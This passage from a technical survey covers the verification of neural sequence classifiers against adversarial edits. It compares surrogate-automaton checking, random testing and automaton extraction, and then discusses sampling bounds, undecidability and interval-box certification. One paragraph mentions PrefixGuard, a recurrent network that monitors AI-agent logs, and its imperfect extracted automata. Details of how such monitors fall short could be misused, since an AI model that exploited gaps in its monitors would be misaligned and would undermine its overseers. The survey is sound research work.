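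Both forms of random testing choose each word without using the labels of earlier words, so after a thousand correct labels the next word is no more likely to be an adversarial example than before. PDV uses each label to improve the surrogate, then picks a word in the neighbourhood that the surrogate marks as a possible adversarial example.

### Extracting the automaton first

Another alternative is to finish learning an automaton and then check it against the specification just once. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call this automaton abstraction and model checking (AAMC). One can extract the automaton with Mayr and Yovine's version of L*, which replaces equivalence queries with random tests, or with a 2018 method by Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav.

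Weiss and colleagues also run L*, but they answer equivalence queries by comparing the hypothesis with a second finite automaton, which they build by dividing the network's space of hidden vectors into finitely many regions. If the two automata disagree on a word, they refine whichever one differs from the network's label. The method stops when the automata agree. As Khmelnitsky and colleagues note, both automata are approximations, so their agreement does not prove that either matches the network.

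AAMC can report spurious counterexamples and miss real ones. If the extraction stopped with the automaton for words ending in b, AAMC would report ab as a counterexample at r = 2, which is spurious because the network labels ab correctly. If the extraction produced an automaton that accepts only words made up entirely of b's, AAMC would find no counterexample, since every word in N_2(L) contains an a, and it would miss abb. A positive result would be reliable if the automaton accepted every word in L(R̄), but extraction from queries does not ensure this.

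Surrogates that work well on average can still produce many spurious counterexamples. *PrefixGuard* (2026) extracts DFAs from a recurrent network that monitors the logs of AI agents and warns of likely failures. The DFAs kept over 90% of the network's score for ranking runs by risk. But on three benchmarks, the network gave only 64% to 88% of the warnings the DFAs gave, and on a fourth only 37% to 76%.

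One can repair AAMC by running the network on each counterexample and resuming the extraction whenever the counterexample is spurious. The result is close to PDV, but PDV starts checking with the first hypothesis and does not need a good approximation of the whole network. The repair is less direct with passive learning. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents a method that learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, without choosing its own queries. Its advantage is that it allows infinite alphabets, such as vectors of numbers, whereas L* needs a finite alphabet because it queries every extension by one letter. Register automata also remove this restriction.

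### Learning only the errors

In 2020, Mayr, Ramiro Visca and Yovine proposed learning the errors directly. Their on-the-fly method uses L* to approximate the intersection of the network's language with the complement of the specification. For robustness, this intersection is L(R̄) ∩ N_r(L), the set of adversarial examples. To answer a membership query, the method runs the network on the word and tests whether the word is in the neighbourhood.

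This intersection can be much simpler than the network's language. If the network is robust, the intersection is empty and a DFA with a single, non-final state recognises it. For the counting classifier at r = 2, the intersection consists of abb, bab and bba, and its smallest DFA has seven states, including the dead state. L* can therefore learn it exactly, whereas the language PDV has to approximate in the same example is not regular.

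The method also treats the specification as a black box, so the neighbourhood need not be regular. For example, if an attacker may replace up to half the letters of a word, the neighbourhood of a* is not regular, and step 2 of PDV could not search it. The on-the-fly method only has to test whether at most half the letters of a given word are b's.

However, learning the errors helps less in finding the first one. A word is already an adversarial example if its membership query returns "yes". Until that happens, every cell of the table contains 0 and the hypothesis accepts nothing, so the method depends on random sampling, as SMC does. If the samples come from all of Σ*, they rarely hit a small neighbourhood. A surrogate for the network has states to search even before the first error is found, which is how PDV got from the refuted word ab to the adversarial example abb in the worked run. After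 a first error, the on-the-fly method becomes more useful, because the learned automaton describes the whole set of errors, not just one.

### Surrogates for transformers

PDV needs only a classifier's labels, so it applies to transformers unchanged. The size of the alphabet is a bigger obstacle than the architecture. The observation table has a row for every extension of every upper prefix, so a surrogate with ten states over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens needs more than half a million rows. Describing the inputs with a smaller alphabet, such as characters or event types, avoids this.

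For some restricted transformers, learning is guaranteed to end in principle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that transformers with strict masking, in which each position attends to a single earlier position, recognise exactly the star-free languages, a subclass of the regular languages. L* could therefore produce only finitely many hypotheses for such a transformer. The theorem does not cover practical transformers, which use soft attention that averages over all earlier positions.

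*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) adapts the method of Weiss and colleagues to transformers. A transformer has no hidden state that it updates letter by letter, so the paper replaces the RNN's hidden vector with the transformer's internal representation of the input. The result is again a DFA, which one could check against a neighbourhood automaton as in AAMC, with the same risk of spurious counterexamples.

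Agarwal and colleagues extract a weighted automaton instead, which assigns each word a number by multiplying the transition weights along each of the word's paths and adding the products. They start from a one-layer transformer. Attention computes a weighted average of vectors, and an RNN can maintain such an average as it reads the word. Their construction takes the attention weights for one particular last letter as given, so an RNN that works for all words would need a separate running average for each possible last letter.

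To get from the RNN to the automaton, they use a table like the one in L*, with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix, but each cell holds the network's numerical output. A weighted automaton with d states can compute the output exactly if and only if the infinite table of all prefixes and suffixes has rank at most d. They limit the prefixes and suffixes to a fixed length, approximate the resulting table with a low-rank matrix, and compute the automaton's weights from that matrix. With GPT-2's tokens and a maximum length of two, the table would have more than 2.5 billion rows and as many columns.

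A weighted automaton is also less convenient for a robustness check than a DFA. Turning its numbers into labels requires a threshold, and the words above the threshold need not form a regular language. Weighted automata include the probabilistic automata from Bollig's undecidability proof, so no algorithm can decide in general whether some word exceeds the threshold. The search in step 2 of PDV would therefore work only for finite neighbourhoods. Agarwal and colleagues instead use their automata to test statistically whether a model's output distribution is close to that of a weighted automaton.

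## What the surrogate check guarantees and what its experiments found

PDV stops when it finds an adversarial example or concludes that the classifier is robust. Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for each outcome, using two numbers between 0 and 1 that the user sets in advance. The number ε limits the total probability of adversarial examples, as in the definition of ε-adversarial robustness, and γ is the accepted risk that a random sample leads to a wrong verdict.

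- If PDV reports a counterexample w, then w is an adversarial example.
- If PDV reports "robust", then the classifier is ε-adversarially robust with probability at least 1 − γ.

The first guarantee has no exceptions, because PDV confirms w on the network itself before reporting it.

The second holds because PDV starts sampling only when its surrogate accepts no word of N_r(L). Every adversarial example is then one of the surrogate errors that the random test checks for. If those errors have total probability below ε, so do the adversarial examples.

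A trained network either is ε-adversarially robust or is not, so the probability 1 − γ describes the sampling. If the network is not robust, PDV reports "robust" in at most a fraction γ of runs. Setting γ = 0.01 does not mean that 99% of "robust" verdicts are correct, because if PDV is run only on networks that are not robust, every such verdict is wrong.

Plain random testing (SMC) on words from the same distribution has the same guarantee, with the same ε and γ. The surrogate helps find counterexamples, and a search that finds none is some further evidence of robustness, but the theorem does not quantify that evidence. In their 2020 preprint, Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe the guarantees of SMC and AAMC as similar to PDV's. This is right for SMC but overstates the guarantee of AAMC, whose counterexamples may be spurious.

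*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* presents a method that learns only the errors and proves a guarantee with the same asymmetry. If the learned language is nonempty, the network certainly violates the requirement, but an empty language gives only an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

### How many random words the test needs

The published algorithm for SMC, which PDV also uses for its random test, draws ln(2/γ)/(2ε²) words. For ε = γ = 0.01, this is 26,492 words. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the observed frequency of an event in n independent draws differs from its true probability by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). (The proof in the journal version by Khmelnitsky and colleagues swaps ε and γ in the formula. The slip does not affect their experiments, which always set the two equal.)

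Hoeffding's inequality applies to any observed error frequency, but the test passes only if that frequency is zero, and that case needs far fewer words. If the errors have total probability at least ε, the probability that a random word is not an error is at most 1 − ε, and the probability that n random words include no errors is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, this bound first falls below 0.01 at n = 459.

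PDV may have to run the test many times, because each error it finds leads to a new surrogate. It stops the first time a surrogate passes, so each round adds to the risk of accepting a bad one. If each test has risk γ, the total risk over k rounds can be as high as kγ. For example, if PDV runs the 459-word test on 20 surrogates in a row, each with errors of total probability exactly 0.01, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. The journal version's proof for PDV covers only a single test.

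Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, solves this problem by making each test stricter than the one before. The i-th test draws

(1/ε)·(ln(1/γ) + i·ln 2)

words, so a bad surrogate passes it with probability at most γ/2ⁱ. The total risk is then at most γ/2 + γ/4 + γ/8 + …, which never exceeds γ however many rounds there are. For ε = γ = 0.01, the first test needs 530 words and each later test about 69 more, so the tenth needs 1,154. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use this schedule in their implementations of PDV and AAMC.

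Repeating the larger Hoeffding test would also be safe in practice. If the errors have probability 0.01, the chance that none of 26,492 sampled words reveals one is about 10⁻¹¹⁶, which would remain negligible even over a billion rounds. But this test needs 50 times as many words as the first test in Angluin's schedule.

### How the distribution affects the verdict

The guarantee for "robust" depends on the probability distribution of the random words. By default, Khmelnitsky and colleagues make all letters equally likely and end the word before each letter with a fixed probability p. Over an alphabet of k letters, a word of length n then has probability (1/k)ⁿ·(1 − p)ⁿ·p, and the mean length is 1/p − 1. They do not calculate the probability of a neighbourhood under this distribution. The figures that follow are not theirs but can be derived from the formula.

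With L = {aⁿ : n ≥ 3}, the Levenshtein distance and r = 2, the counting classifier has three adversarial examples, abb, bab and bba. Their total probability is (3/8)·(1 − p)³·p. At p = 0.1, this is 0.027, so the classifier is not ε-adversarially robust for ε = 0.01. At p = 0.02, it is 0.0071, so the same classifier with the same errors satisfies the definition. The only difference is that the mean length of the random words increases from 9 letters to 49.

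PDV can still report abb at p = 0.02 because it finds this word by searching the surrogate. A counterexample therefore does not show that a classifier violates the definition of ε-adversarial robustness.

For a single long word, the definition places no effective constraint on the classifier. Suppose L contains one word of length 50 over two letters, and take the Hamming ball of radius 5 around it. Setting p = 1/51 gives words of length 50 the highest possible probability, but each still has a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, and all 2,369,936 words in the ball together have about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The classifier is therefore ε-adversarially robust at ε = 0.01 even if it mislabels every word in the ball except the one in L. A sample of 26,492 words has about a 1 in 2.5 million chance of containing any word from the ball.

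An infinite L can have the same problem. For the web shop's log format with its five event types, the Levenshtein distance and r = 1, the entire neighbourhood has probability below 0.008 at p = 0.02, so no classifier can violate the definition at ε = 0.01. At p = 0.1, the logs missing their "log in", "pay" or "log out" event alone have a total probability of 0.015, so a classifier that mislabels all of them violates it.

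It is therefore worth computing the probability of N_r(L) before running the network. If it is below ε, the verdict "robust" is true of every classifier and gives no information about the one under test. The probability can be computed from a DFA for the neighbourhood by solving a system of linear equations for the probability of reaching a final state from each state.

Lowering ε is impractical as a remedy. To allow errors on at most 1% of the probability of the ball around the 50-letter word, ε would have to be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³, and even a single test would then need about 30 trillion random words. Khmelnitsky and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty, writing that the distribution must "somehow" take the network and the property into account.

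### Sampling inside the neighbourhood

The obvious remedy is to draw words only from N_r(L), as SMC and NAG-SMC do in the robustness experiments. The same theorem then applies to a distribution on the neighbourhood, and ε bounds the probability that a word drawn from it is adversarial. With uniform sampling, this probability is the fraction of words in the neighbourhood that are adversarial. The table shows how many adversarial examples can remain around a word of length 50 over a two-letter alphabet when this fraction is below 0.01.

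| Radius r | Words in the Hamming ball | Most adversarial examples allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,276 | 12 |
| 3 | 20,876 | 208 |
| 4 | 251,176 | 2,511 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 | 23,699 |

At radius 5, a classifier with 23,699 adversarial examples in the ball still satisfies the condition. The condition may be good enough if the edits are random recording errors that are about as likely to produce one word in the ball as another. It offers little protection against an attacker, who needs only one of these words and can search for it. If the ball contains exactly one adversarial example, 26,492 uniform draws have about a 1.1% chance of including it.

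Uniform sampling also draws mostly words with the maximum number of edits. About 89% of the words in the radius-5 ball differ from the original in exactly five positions, while only 50 words differ in one. A sample of 26,492 words contains about 0.6 of those 50 on average. A classifier could mislabel all 50 and still pass, so a check at radius 5 does not replace one at radius 1.

Up to radius 3, the ball has fewer words than the number of samples the Hoeffding formula requires, so running the network on every word takes less computation than sampling and gives an exact answer. For longer words, this is possible only at smaller radii. A word of length 500 has 501 words in its ball of radius 1 but 125,251 in its ball of radius 2.

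### Finding mistakes in networks with errors

The largest experiment by Khmelnitsky and colleagues tests PDV on ordinary specifications, not on robustness. They generated 30 random DFAs with at most 30 states over a five-letter alphabet, and for each DFA they trained an LSTM on words it had labelled. They kept only the networks that classified more than 95% of their training words correctly. They then created up to five specifications from each DFA, each time making a different set of its non-final states final.

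Each specification therefore accepts every word that the original DFA accepts, and possibly more. A network that had learned its DFA perfectly would satisfy all its specifications, so any counterexample is a classification error. The experiments used 138 pairs of a network and a specification, and each method had ten minutes per pair, with ε = γ = 0.0005.

| Method | Average time | Pairs with a mistake found | Average counterexample length | Average network queries |
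|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDV | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |
| SMC | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| AAMC | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |

PDV was more than four times as fast as SMC and used about a tenth of the queries, but it found mistakes in 13 fewer pairs. This is consistent with its guarantee, because PDV may have run out of time on some of these pairs, and on others the errors may have had a total probability below ε. SMC can find such rare errors because it often draws far more words than PDV.

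PDV's shorter counterexamples are a clear advantage, because it is easier to see what went wrong in a word of 11 letters than in one of 111. PDV could also extend 81 of its 109 counterexamples to "faulty flows", which are families of errors made by repeating part of a word.

AAMC performed worst because it tries to approximate the whole network before it checks anything. Its final automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for PDV. According to the 2020 preprint, AAMC's extraction step used Angluin's version of L* with random tests, so the result does not show how AAMC would perform with the extraction method of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav.

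The experiment provides little evidence about positive verdicts, because at least 122 of the 138 pairs contained a mistake. At ε = γ = 0.0005, the Hoeffding formula requires about 16.6 million words for a positive verdict. SMC averaged 286,063 queries per run, or about 39 million over all 138 runs, so it can have confirmed at most two of the other 16 pairs. Most of those 16 runs probably hit the ten-minute time limit. This would also fit the average time of 92 seconds per run, since 16 ten-minute runs would contribute about 70 seconds to it.

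In a second experiment, Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven networks to recognise contact sequences. A contact sequence is a list of people along which an infection could have passed, given the order in which they met. The data came from recorded contacts in places such as a hospital, a school and a conference. The specification ignored the times of the meetings and required only that each person in the list had met the next.

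All three methods found a mistake in every network, although the networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data. PDV took 0.41 seconds on average, SMC 0.48 and AAMC 656. PDV's counterexamples all had length 2, while SMC's averaged about 13. One SMC counterexample of length 71 accounts for most of that difference, and the other six had lengths between 2 and 7.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues conclude from the short counterexamples that the networks had failed to learn some contacts or had learned false ones. But the valid training sequences ranged in length from 5 to 15, so a list of two people was shorter than any of them. This unfamiliar length may have contributed to the errors as much as the contacts did.

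### Comparing ways to draw the random words

The journal version repeats the experiment on the random DFAs, using three ways of drawing words for PDV's test. This time, each run had a limit of 300 seconds on a computer with a Core i7 processor.

Drawing letters at random found 94 mistakes in an average of 89 seconds. Drawing both words that the current surrogate accepts and words that it rejects found 109 mistakes in 37.6 seconds. Searching for words near the network's threshold, with each word ranked by 1/|v(w) − 0.5| where v(w) is its score, found only 30 mistakes in 176.6 seconds. Khmelnitsky and colleagues suggest that this priority function does not steer the search towards likely mistakes and that a better one might.

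The networks and specifications were the same each time, so the method of choosing words alone changed the number of mistakes found by a factor of more than three. It also changes the guarantee, because only the first method draws independent words from the fixed distribution in the definition of ε.

The second method, which did best, draws from a distribution that changes with every surrogate. The implementation also tries to avoid drawing the same word twice, so the draws are not independent. The third method searches systematically instead of sampling from a fixed distribution, so neither Hoeffding's inequality nor the simpler bound (1 − ε)ⁿ applies. Any counterexample found by the three methods is still certain to be genuine, but the theorem's proof covers a "robust" verdict only under the first.

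### The robustness experiments

To test robustness, Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained LSTMs on the four languages with specially chosen distances: the words of even length, the words of the form c(a+b)*c, the alternating-bit protocol and the shopping site. For each language, they drew 100 positive and 100 negative words of length 50 to 500 from the test set. They checked the neighbourhood of each word at radii 1 to 5, with ε = γ = 0.01.

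All the networks had reached 100% accuracy, and PDV, SMC and NAG-SMC all reported them robust. On the two simple languages, PDV took 15.70 seconds on average, SMC 24.04 and NAG-SMC 32.5. On the protocol and the shopping site, PDV usually took 10 to 20 seconds regardless of the length of the word, while the times of the other two methods grew linearly with length. SMC and NAG-SMC were faster on short words. (The paper puts this advantage at lengths below 30, although it gives the range of lengths as 50 to 500.)

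PDV returned "robust" in every experiment, so the results measure only its speed. Testing whether it detects adversarial examples inside a ball would require including networks known to have some.

The languages are also very easy for L*. The words of even length need only a two-state DFA, and the protocol needs four states. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call the protocol and the shopping site real-world examples, but they generated the training words from these small automata. If a network has learned such a language perfectly, L* quickly finds the exact automaton, and PDV only has to confirm it with a random sample. A film-review classifier with thousands of words in its alphabet would be a very different test.

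The comparison of running times may also be biased against SMC. Khmelnitsky and colleagues report using Angluin's smaller samples for PDV and AAMC, but not for SMC. If their code follows the published algorithms, SMC ran the network on 26,492 words for each verdict, while PDV's first random test used 530. SMC needs no correction for repeated tests, so 459 words would have given it the same guarantee. If its running time is proportional to the number of words, its average time would have been about 0.4 seconds, far below PDV's.

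PDV's time barely depends on the length of the input, for a similar reason. SMC runs the network on edited versions of the input, so a longer input makes every run slower. If PDV draws its random words from all of Σ*, as in the published algorithm, their lengths don't depend on the input, but the sample almost never includes a word from the neighbourhood. If the surrogate suggests no counterexample either, PDV can report "robust" without running the network on any edited version of the input.

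### Recurrent networks that failed

An earlier study did find adversarial examples for networks with nearly perfect test accuracy. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Qinglong Wang and colleagues examined networks trained on the Tomita grammars, seven regular languages over 0 and 1 that researchers often use to test recurrent networks. They used three of the seven:

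- Grammar 3: after every unbroken run of 1s of odd length, the number of 0s that follow in a row is even.
- Grammar 4: the string does not contain 000.
- Grammar 7: the string has the form 0\*1\*0\*1\*, meaning a block of 0s, a block of 1s, another block of 0s and another block of 1s, any of which may be empty.

The experiments left out the other four grammars because almost any single edit to one of their positive strings makes it negative, so hardly any edits should preserve the label.

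The study compared five types of recurrent network with roughly the same number of parameters. The Elman network is the simplest kind of RNN. The second-order network and the multiplicative-integration network (MI-RNN) multiply the state and the letter's vector together. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the LSTM control what the network keeps in its state.

All the networks had learned their grammars well on short strings. Wang and colleagues tested them on strings of length 200. In each of 30 trials, they drew 100 positive and 100 negative strings that the network classified correctly, and looked for a single edit that changed the network's label but not the correct label, as determined by the grammar's true DFA. The table gives the average share of strings for which they found no such edit.

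| Grammar and label | Second-order | Elman | MI-RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, positive | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3, negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 4, positive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4, negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7, positive | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 7, negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

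On grammar 3, the Elman network failed on about 96% of the positive strings, all of which it had classified correctly before the edit. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on strings of length 100 to 200 and concluded that this network does not generalise to long strings. The LSTM, the type of network used in the PDV experiments, failed a few times on grammars 3 and 7, while the second-order network and the MI-RNN had no failures.

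The paper's algorithm goes through all strings within one edit of the input. For a string of length 200 over two letters, there are between 404 and 603 of these, so a complete check is easy. A string that passes is exactly robust at radius 1, apart from edits that change the true label, and this result does not depend on a choice of ε or distribution. The tested strings are a random sample, so the result does not extend to all strings of length 200.

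A random test on words from Σ* would probably miss the Elman network's failures. If the words have a mean length of 9, the chance that one has at least 200 letters is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With a mean length of 50, the chance rises to about 2%, so a sample of 530 words would contain about ten such words. But even these would almost never be close to a positive string of grammar 3, because a single 0101 breaks the rule and a random string of 200 letters contains about twelve on average.

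## Bounding the network's hidden state over the whole neighbourhood

PDV bases a "robust" verdict on random words. Exact robustness requires a proof about the network itself that holds for every word in N_r(L). One approach is to compute bounds on the hidden state that hold for all these words at once.

### What an algorithm can decide

If L is finite, N_r(L) is finite too, and we can run the network on every word in it. For infinite L, the earlier undecidability proof for RNNs used a deletion, which the Hamming distance does not allow, but a substitution also works. Take any network T over Σ and add two letters, # and $. Let R label $w negative exactly when T labels w positive, and let it label every word that does not begin with $ positive. Let L contain the words #w, where w is any nonempty word over Σ. One substitution turns #w into $w, and no other single substitution can change the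 label. R is therefore robust on L at radius 1 exactly when T labels no nonempty word positive, which is again the undecidable question from Bollig's theorem.

Bollig's proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Two rules each translate every letter into a string of bits, and the task is to decide whether some nonempty word has the same translation under both. A network can store a string of bits as one number p, which starts at 0 and becomes (u + p)/2 when the next bit is u. The bits 1, 1, 0 give 1/2, then 3/4, then 3/8. If every letter's translation starts with 1, different translations give different numbers. The network computes p₁ and p₂ for the two translations of its input and combines them into y = (p₁ + 1 − p₂)/2, which equals 1/2 exactly when the translations agree. To turn this equality test into a threshold test, Bollig uses y(1 −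 y), which reaches 1/4 only at y = 1/2.

This construction needs one more binary digit for every bit it stores, but real hardware gives each number a fixed number of digits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, observe that an RNN with D hidden numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. Its language is therefore regular, and we could decide robustness by searching the product of this automaton and the neighbourhood automaton. A network with a single 8-bit hidden number has only 256 states, but networks of realistic size have too many to search in practice.

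For transformers, the answer depends on the type of attention and on the arithmetic. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) studies softmax attention, the usual kind in practice, with exact arithmetic. It proves that such transformers can test any combination of polynomial inequalities in the letter counts. For example, a transformer can recognise the words in which the square of the number of a's is one more than twice the square of the number of b's, such as aaabb. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers (Hilbert's tenth problem), so it is undecidable whether a softmax transformer labels at least one word positive, even with only two attention layers and no information about letter order. The argument with # and $ carries over to robustness. Let R label a word negative exactly when it contains $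 but no # and its other letters satisfy the equation, which is again a condition on letter counts.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove that satisfiability is undecidable for transformers with sufficiently rich positional information and hard attention, which ignores all positions except those with the highest score. The problem stays undecidable if the number of bits of precision grows with the logarithm of the word's length. With a fixed number of bits it becomes decidable, but no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. It is also decidable for words of length at most n, and NP-complete if we measure the running time against n itself. The ball around a single word contains only words of limited length, so an adversarial example in it is easy to check, but finding one may take exponential time.

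Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers with unique hard attention, where each position attends to exactly one position. Every such transformer has an equivalent finite automaton, so robustness is decidable. But the automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer, and deciding whether the transformer accepts at least one word is EXPSPACE-complete. Bergsträßer and colleagues also construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n but whose shortest accepted word has at least 2^(2^n) letters. For n = 6, this is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ letters, so a search through short words would never find an accepted word.

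### Boxes on the states of the neighbourhood automaton

A verifier can avoid these obstacles if it may answer "don't know". It is sound if it never certifies a classifier that has an adversarial example. To build a sound verifier for RNNs, we can use the neighbourhood automaton B, whose states (q, j) pair a state of the automaton for L with the number of edits so far. We give each (q, j) a box, which consists of an interval for every hidden number. The box must contain every hidden state the network can be in after reading a word that takes B to (q, j). We compute the boxes in four steps:

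1. Give the start state a box that contains only the network's initial hidden state.
2. Push boxes along transitions. If B reads the letter x, compute a new box that contains the network's next state for every hidden state in the old one. If B makes a silent move for a deleted letter, copy the box, since the network reads nothing.
3. If several transitions lead to the same (q, j), merge their boxes into the smallest box that contains them all.
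4. At each final state of B, compute a lower bound on the network's score. If every lower bound reaches the threshold, the network labels all of N_r(L) positive.

Interval arithmetic propagates the bounds through the network. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Multiplying by a positive weight scales both ends, and a negative weight also swaps them. For an increasing function such as tanh, applying the function to each end gives the new interval. An LSTM also multiplies two intervals together, and the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends bound the result. An implementation should round lower ends down and upper ends up, so that rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof.

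The method is sound. Every word in N_r(L) has a path through B to a final state. The network's initial state lies in the first box, and each push or copy keeps the current state inside the next box. Merging only enlarges boxes, so the final hidden state lies in the box at the end of the path, and step 4 has checked every point in that box.

We can write the counting classifier as an RNN with one hidden number, which starts at 0, goes up by 1 on a and down by 1 on b. The label is positive if the final value is at least 0. For L = {aaa} and the Hamming distance, the method computes the following values:

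| Letters read | 0 edits | 1 edit | 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

Each box contains a single number, because the number of edits determines how many b's the network has read. The values in the last row are 3, 1 and −1, so the method certifies r = 1. It does not certify r = 2, which is correct because the network reaches −1 on abb, bab and bba.

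Without the edit count, each state of B would record only the position. Every letter could then be a or b, so the box after three letters would be [−3, 3]. This box is right for three substitutions but far too wide for one, so the method would certify nothing.

With the Levenshtein distance and r = 1, words with different hidden values reach the same state. After one edit to aaa, the final value is 1 for a substitution, 2 for a deletion or an inserted b, and 4 for an inserted a. The merged box is [1, 4], which also includes numbers such as 3 that no edited word produces. These extra numbers don't affect the result here, because the lower end of the box is still positive.

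### How boxes lose precision

Merging can also make the test fail on a robust classifier. Suppose a network implements the counting classifier by storing the numbers of a's and b's separately and labelling a word positive if it has at least as many a's as b's. Let L = {a} and allow one insertion or deletion. The possible words after one edit are the empty word, aa, ab and ba, all positive. Their counts are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the merged box allows 0 to 2 a's and 0 to 1 b's. The test fails because this box contains (0, 1), which would be labelled negative. The version with one hidden number gives [0, 2] and passes. Whether boxes can certify a classifier therefore depends on how the network represents its information, even when the labels are identical.

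Boxes also tend to widen as the word gets longer. For example, a network might rotate a pair of hidden numbers by 45 degrees at each letter. Rotation preserves distances, so a small set of hidden states stays small. But a box has horizontal and vertical sides, so the smallest box around a square rotated by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. Enclosing the set in a new box after every letter compounds this factor, and after 50 letters the box is more than 33 million times as wide as it was at the start.

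One remedy is to keep several boxes per state and merge them only when there are too many. Another is to replace boxes with shapes that preserve relations between the hidden numbers. A zonotope, for instance, is the image of a high-dimensional cube under a linear map, so applying further linear maps, such as rotations, adds no error. Both remedies take more computation.

For a two-letter word of length 50 and Hamming radius 5, the basic method needs 525 pushes. Running the network separately on all 2,369,936 words in the ball would take more than 118 million steps.

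### Loops when L is infinite

If L is infinite, its automaton has a loop, and one pass through the states is no longer enough. We have to continue until every push from one box ends inside the box of the next state. The boxes are then a fixed point of the procedure.

For L = {aⁿ : n ≥ 3}, the automaton counts up to three a's and then loops on a. The box for the last state with zero edits starts as [3, 3] and grows to [3, 4], [3, 5] and so on indefinitely. Program analysers usually stop this growth by widening, which replaces a moving bound with infinity. The box [3, ∞) is stable because another pass around the loop gives [4, ∞), which lies inside it.

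With the Levenshtein distance and r = 1, this takes eight boxes. The final state with one edit has a lower end of 1, which comes from aaa, since longer words leave a larger surplus after one edit. The eight boxes therefore prove exact robustness on infinitely many inputs. At r = 2, the lower end falls to −1, so the method certifies nothing.

Checking that a proposed collection of boxes is stable takes one pass over the transitions. Finding stable boxes that are narrow enough to determine the label is harder. The output of an LSTM cell always lies between −1 and 1, so stable bounds on it are easy to find, but they are usually too wide. Because of the undecidability result, no search for suitable boxes or other shapes can succeed for every robust network.

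*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) looks for related stable bounds for simple RNNs with numeric inputs. An earlier approach, unrolling, makes a copy of the network for each time step and verifies the result as one large network without loops. This quickly becomes impractical because the worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Jacoby and colleagues instead keep a single copy, add the time t as an input, and bound the stored values by a function of t.

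In their small example, the inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the stored value before step t is at most 3(t − 1), so the output cannot exceed 15 in five steps. A separate check confirms that the proposed bound holds at the start and that each step preserves it. On networks for speaker recognition, the method was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling.

Their method still requires a maximum number of time steps, but an infinite L has no longest word. If the bounds depend on (q, j) instead of t, a finite number of them can cover words of every length, as in the example with eight boxes.

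### Bounds for substitutions

Early work on text used interval bounds mainly for substitutions. Po-Sen Huang and colleagues (2019) used them to certify robustness to symbol substitutions in convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring letters through fixed-size windows. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) also applied them to LSTMs. Each English word has a list of permitted replacements, and a box encloses the vectors of these replacements. The verifier feeds the boxes to the network in place of the original vectors.

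This approach does not need to count edits if any number of words may change. With short lists of synonyms, the boxes may be small enough to certify robustness. In the one-number example, where every a may become a b, they give the interval [−3, 3].

Jia and colleagues also tested whether an LSTM could keep information over many steps and be certifiable. The label was positive if the first and last words of a sequence were equal, and an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. They trained the network on 4,000 random sequences of 3 to 10 words, with an objective that rewarded certified robustness, and it reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. Training had to begin without the certified objective; otherwise the model got stuck in a poor solution. The result shows that training can prevent harmful widening of the bounds for up to ten steps,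 but the LSTMs in the PDV experiments read much longer inputs, words of 50 to 500 letters.

One can also limit the number of substitutions geometrically. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) encloses edited strings in a convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing a set of points, and enlarges it according to the number of edits. For example, if we encode a as 1 and b as −1, aaa becomes the point (1, 1, 1). The three single substitutions give (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). For two edits, we double each point's distance from (1, 1, 1), giving (−3, 1, 1), (1, −3, 1) and (1, 1, −3). The point for bba, (−1, −1, 1), lies halfway between the first two, so the enlarged hull contains it. Every point in this hull has a coordinate sum of at least −1, the same bound as in the table for two edits.

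This works well for aaa because the network only adds up its inputs. The enlarged hull also contains points such as (−3, 1, 1), which represent no word, and these may make the bound too loose for a more complicated network. Insertions and deletions change the number of coordinates, so this simple construction does not apply to them.

### ARC and programmed edits

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) uses a method much like boxes on (q, j), called Abstract Recursive Certification (ARC). The user writes a list of transformations, each with a condition for when it applies, the permitted replacements, and a maximum number of uses. In the paper's example, one transformation deletes "to" or "the", and another changes "movie" to "film" or "movies".

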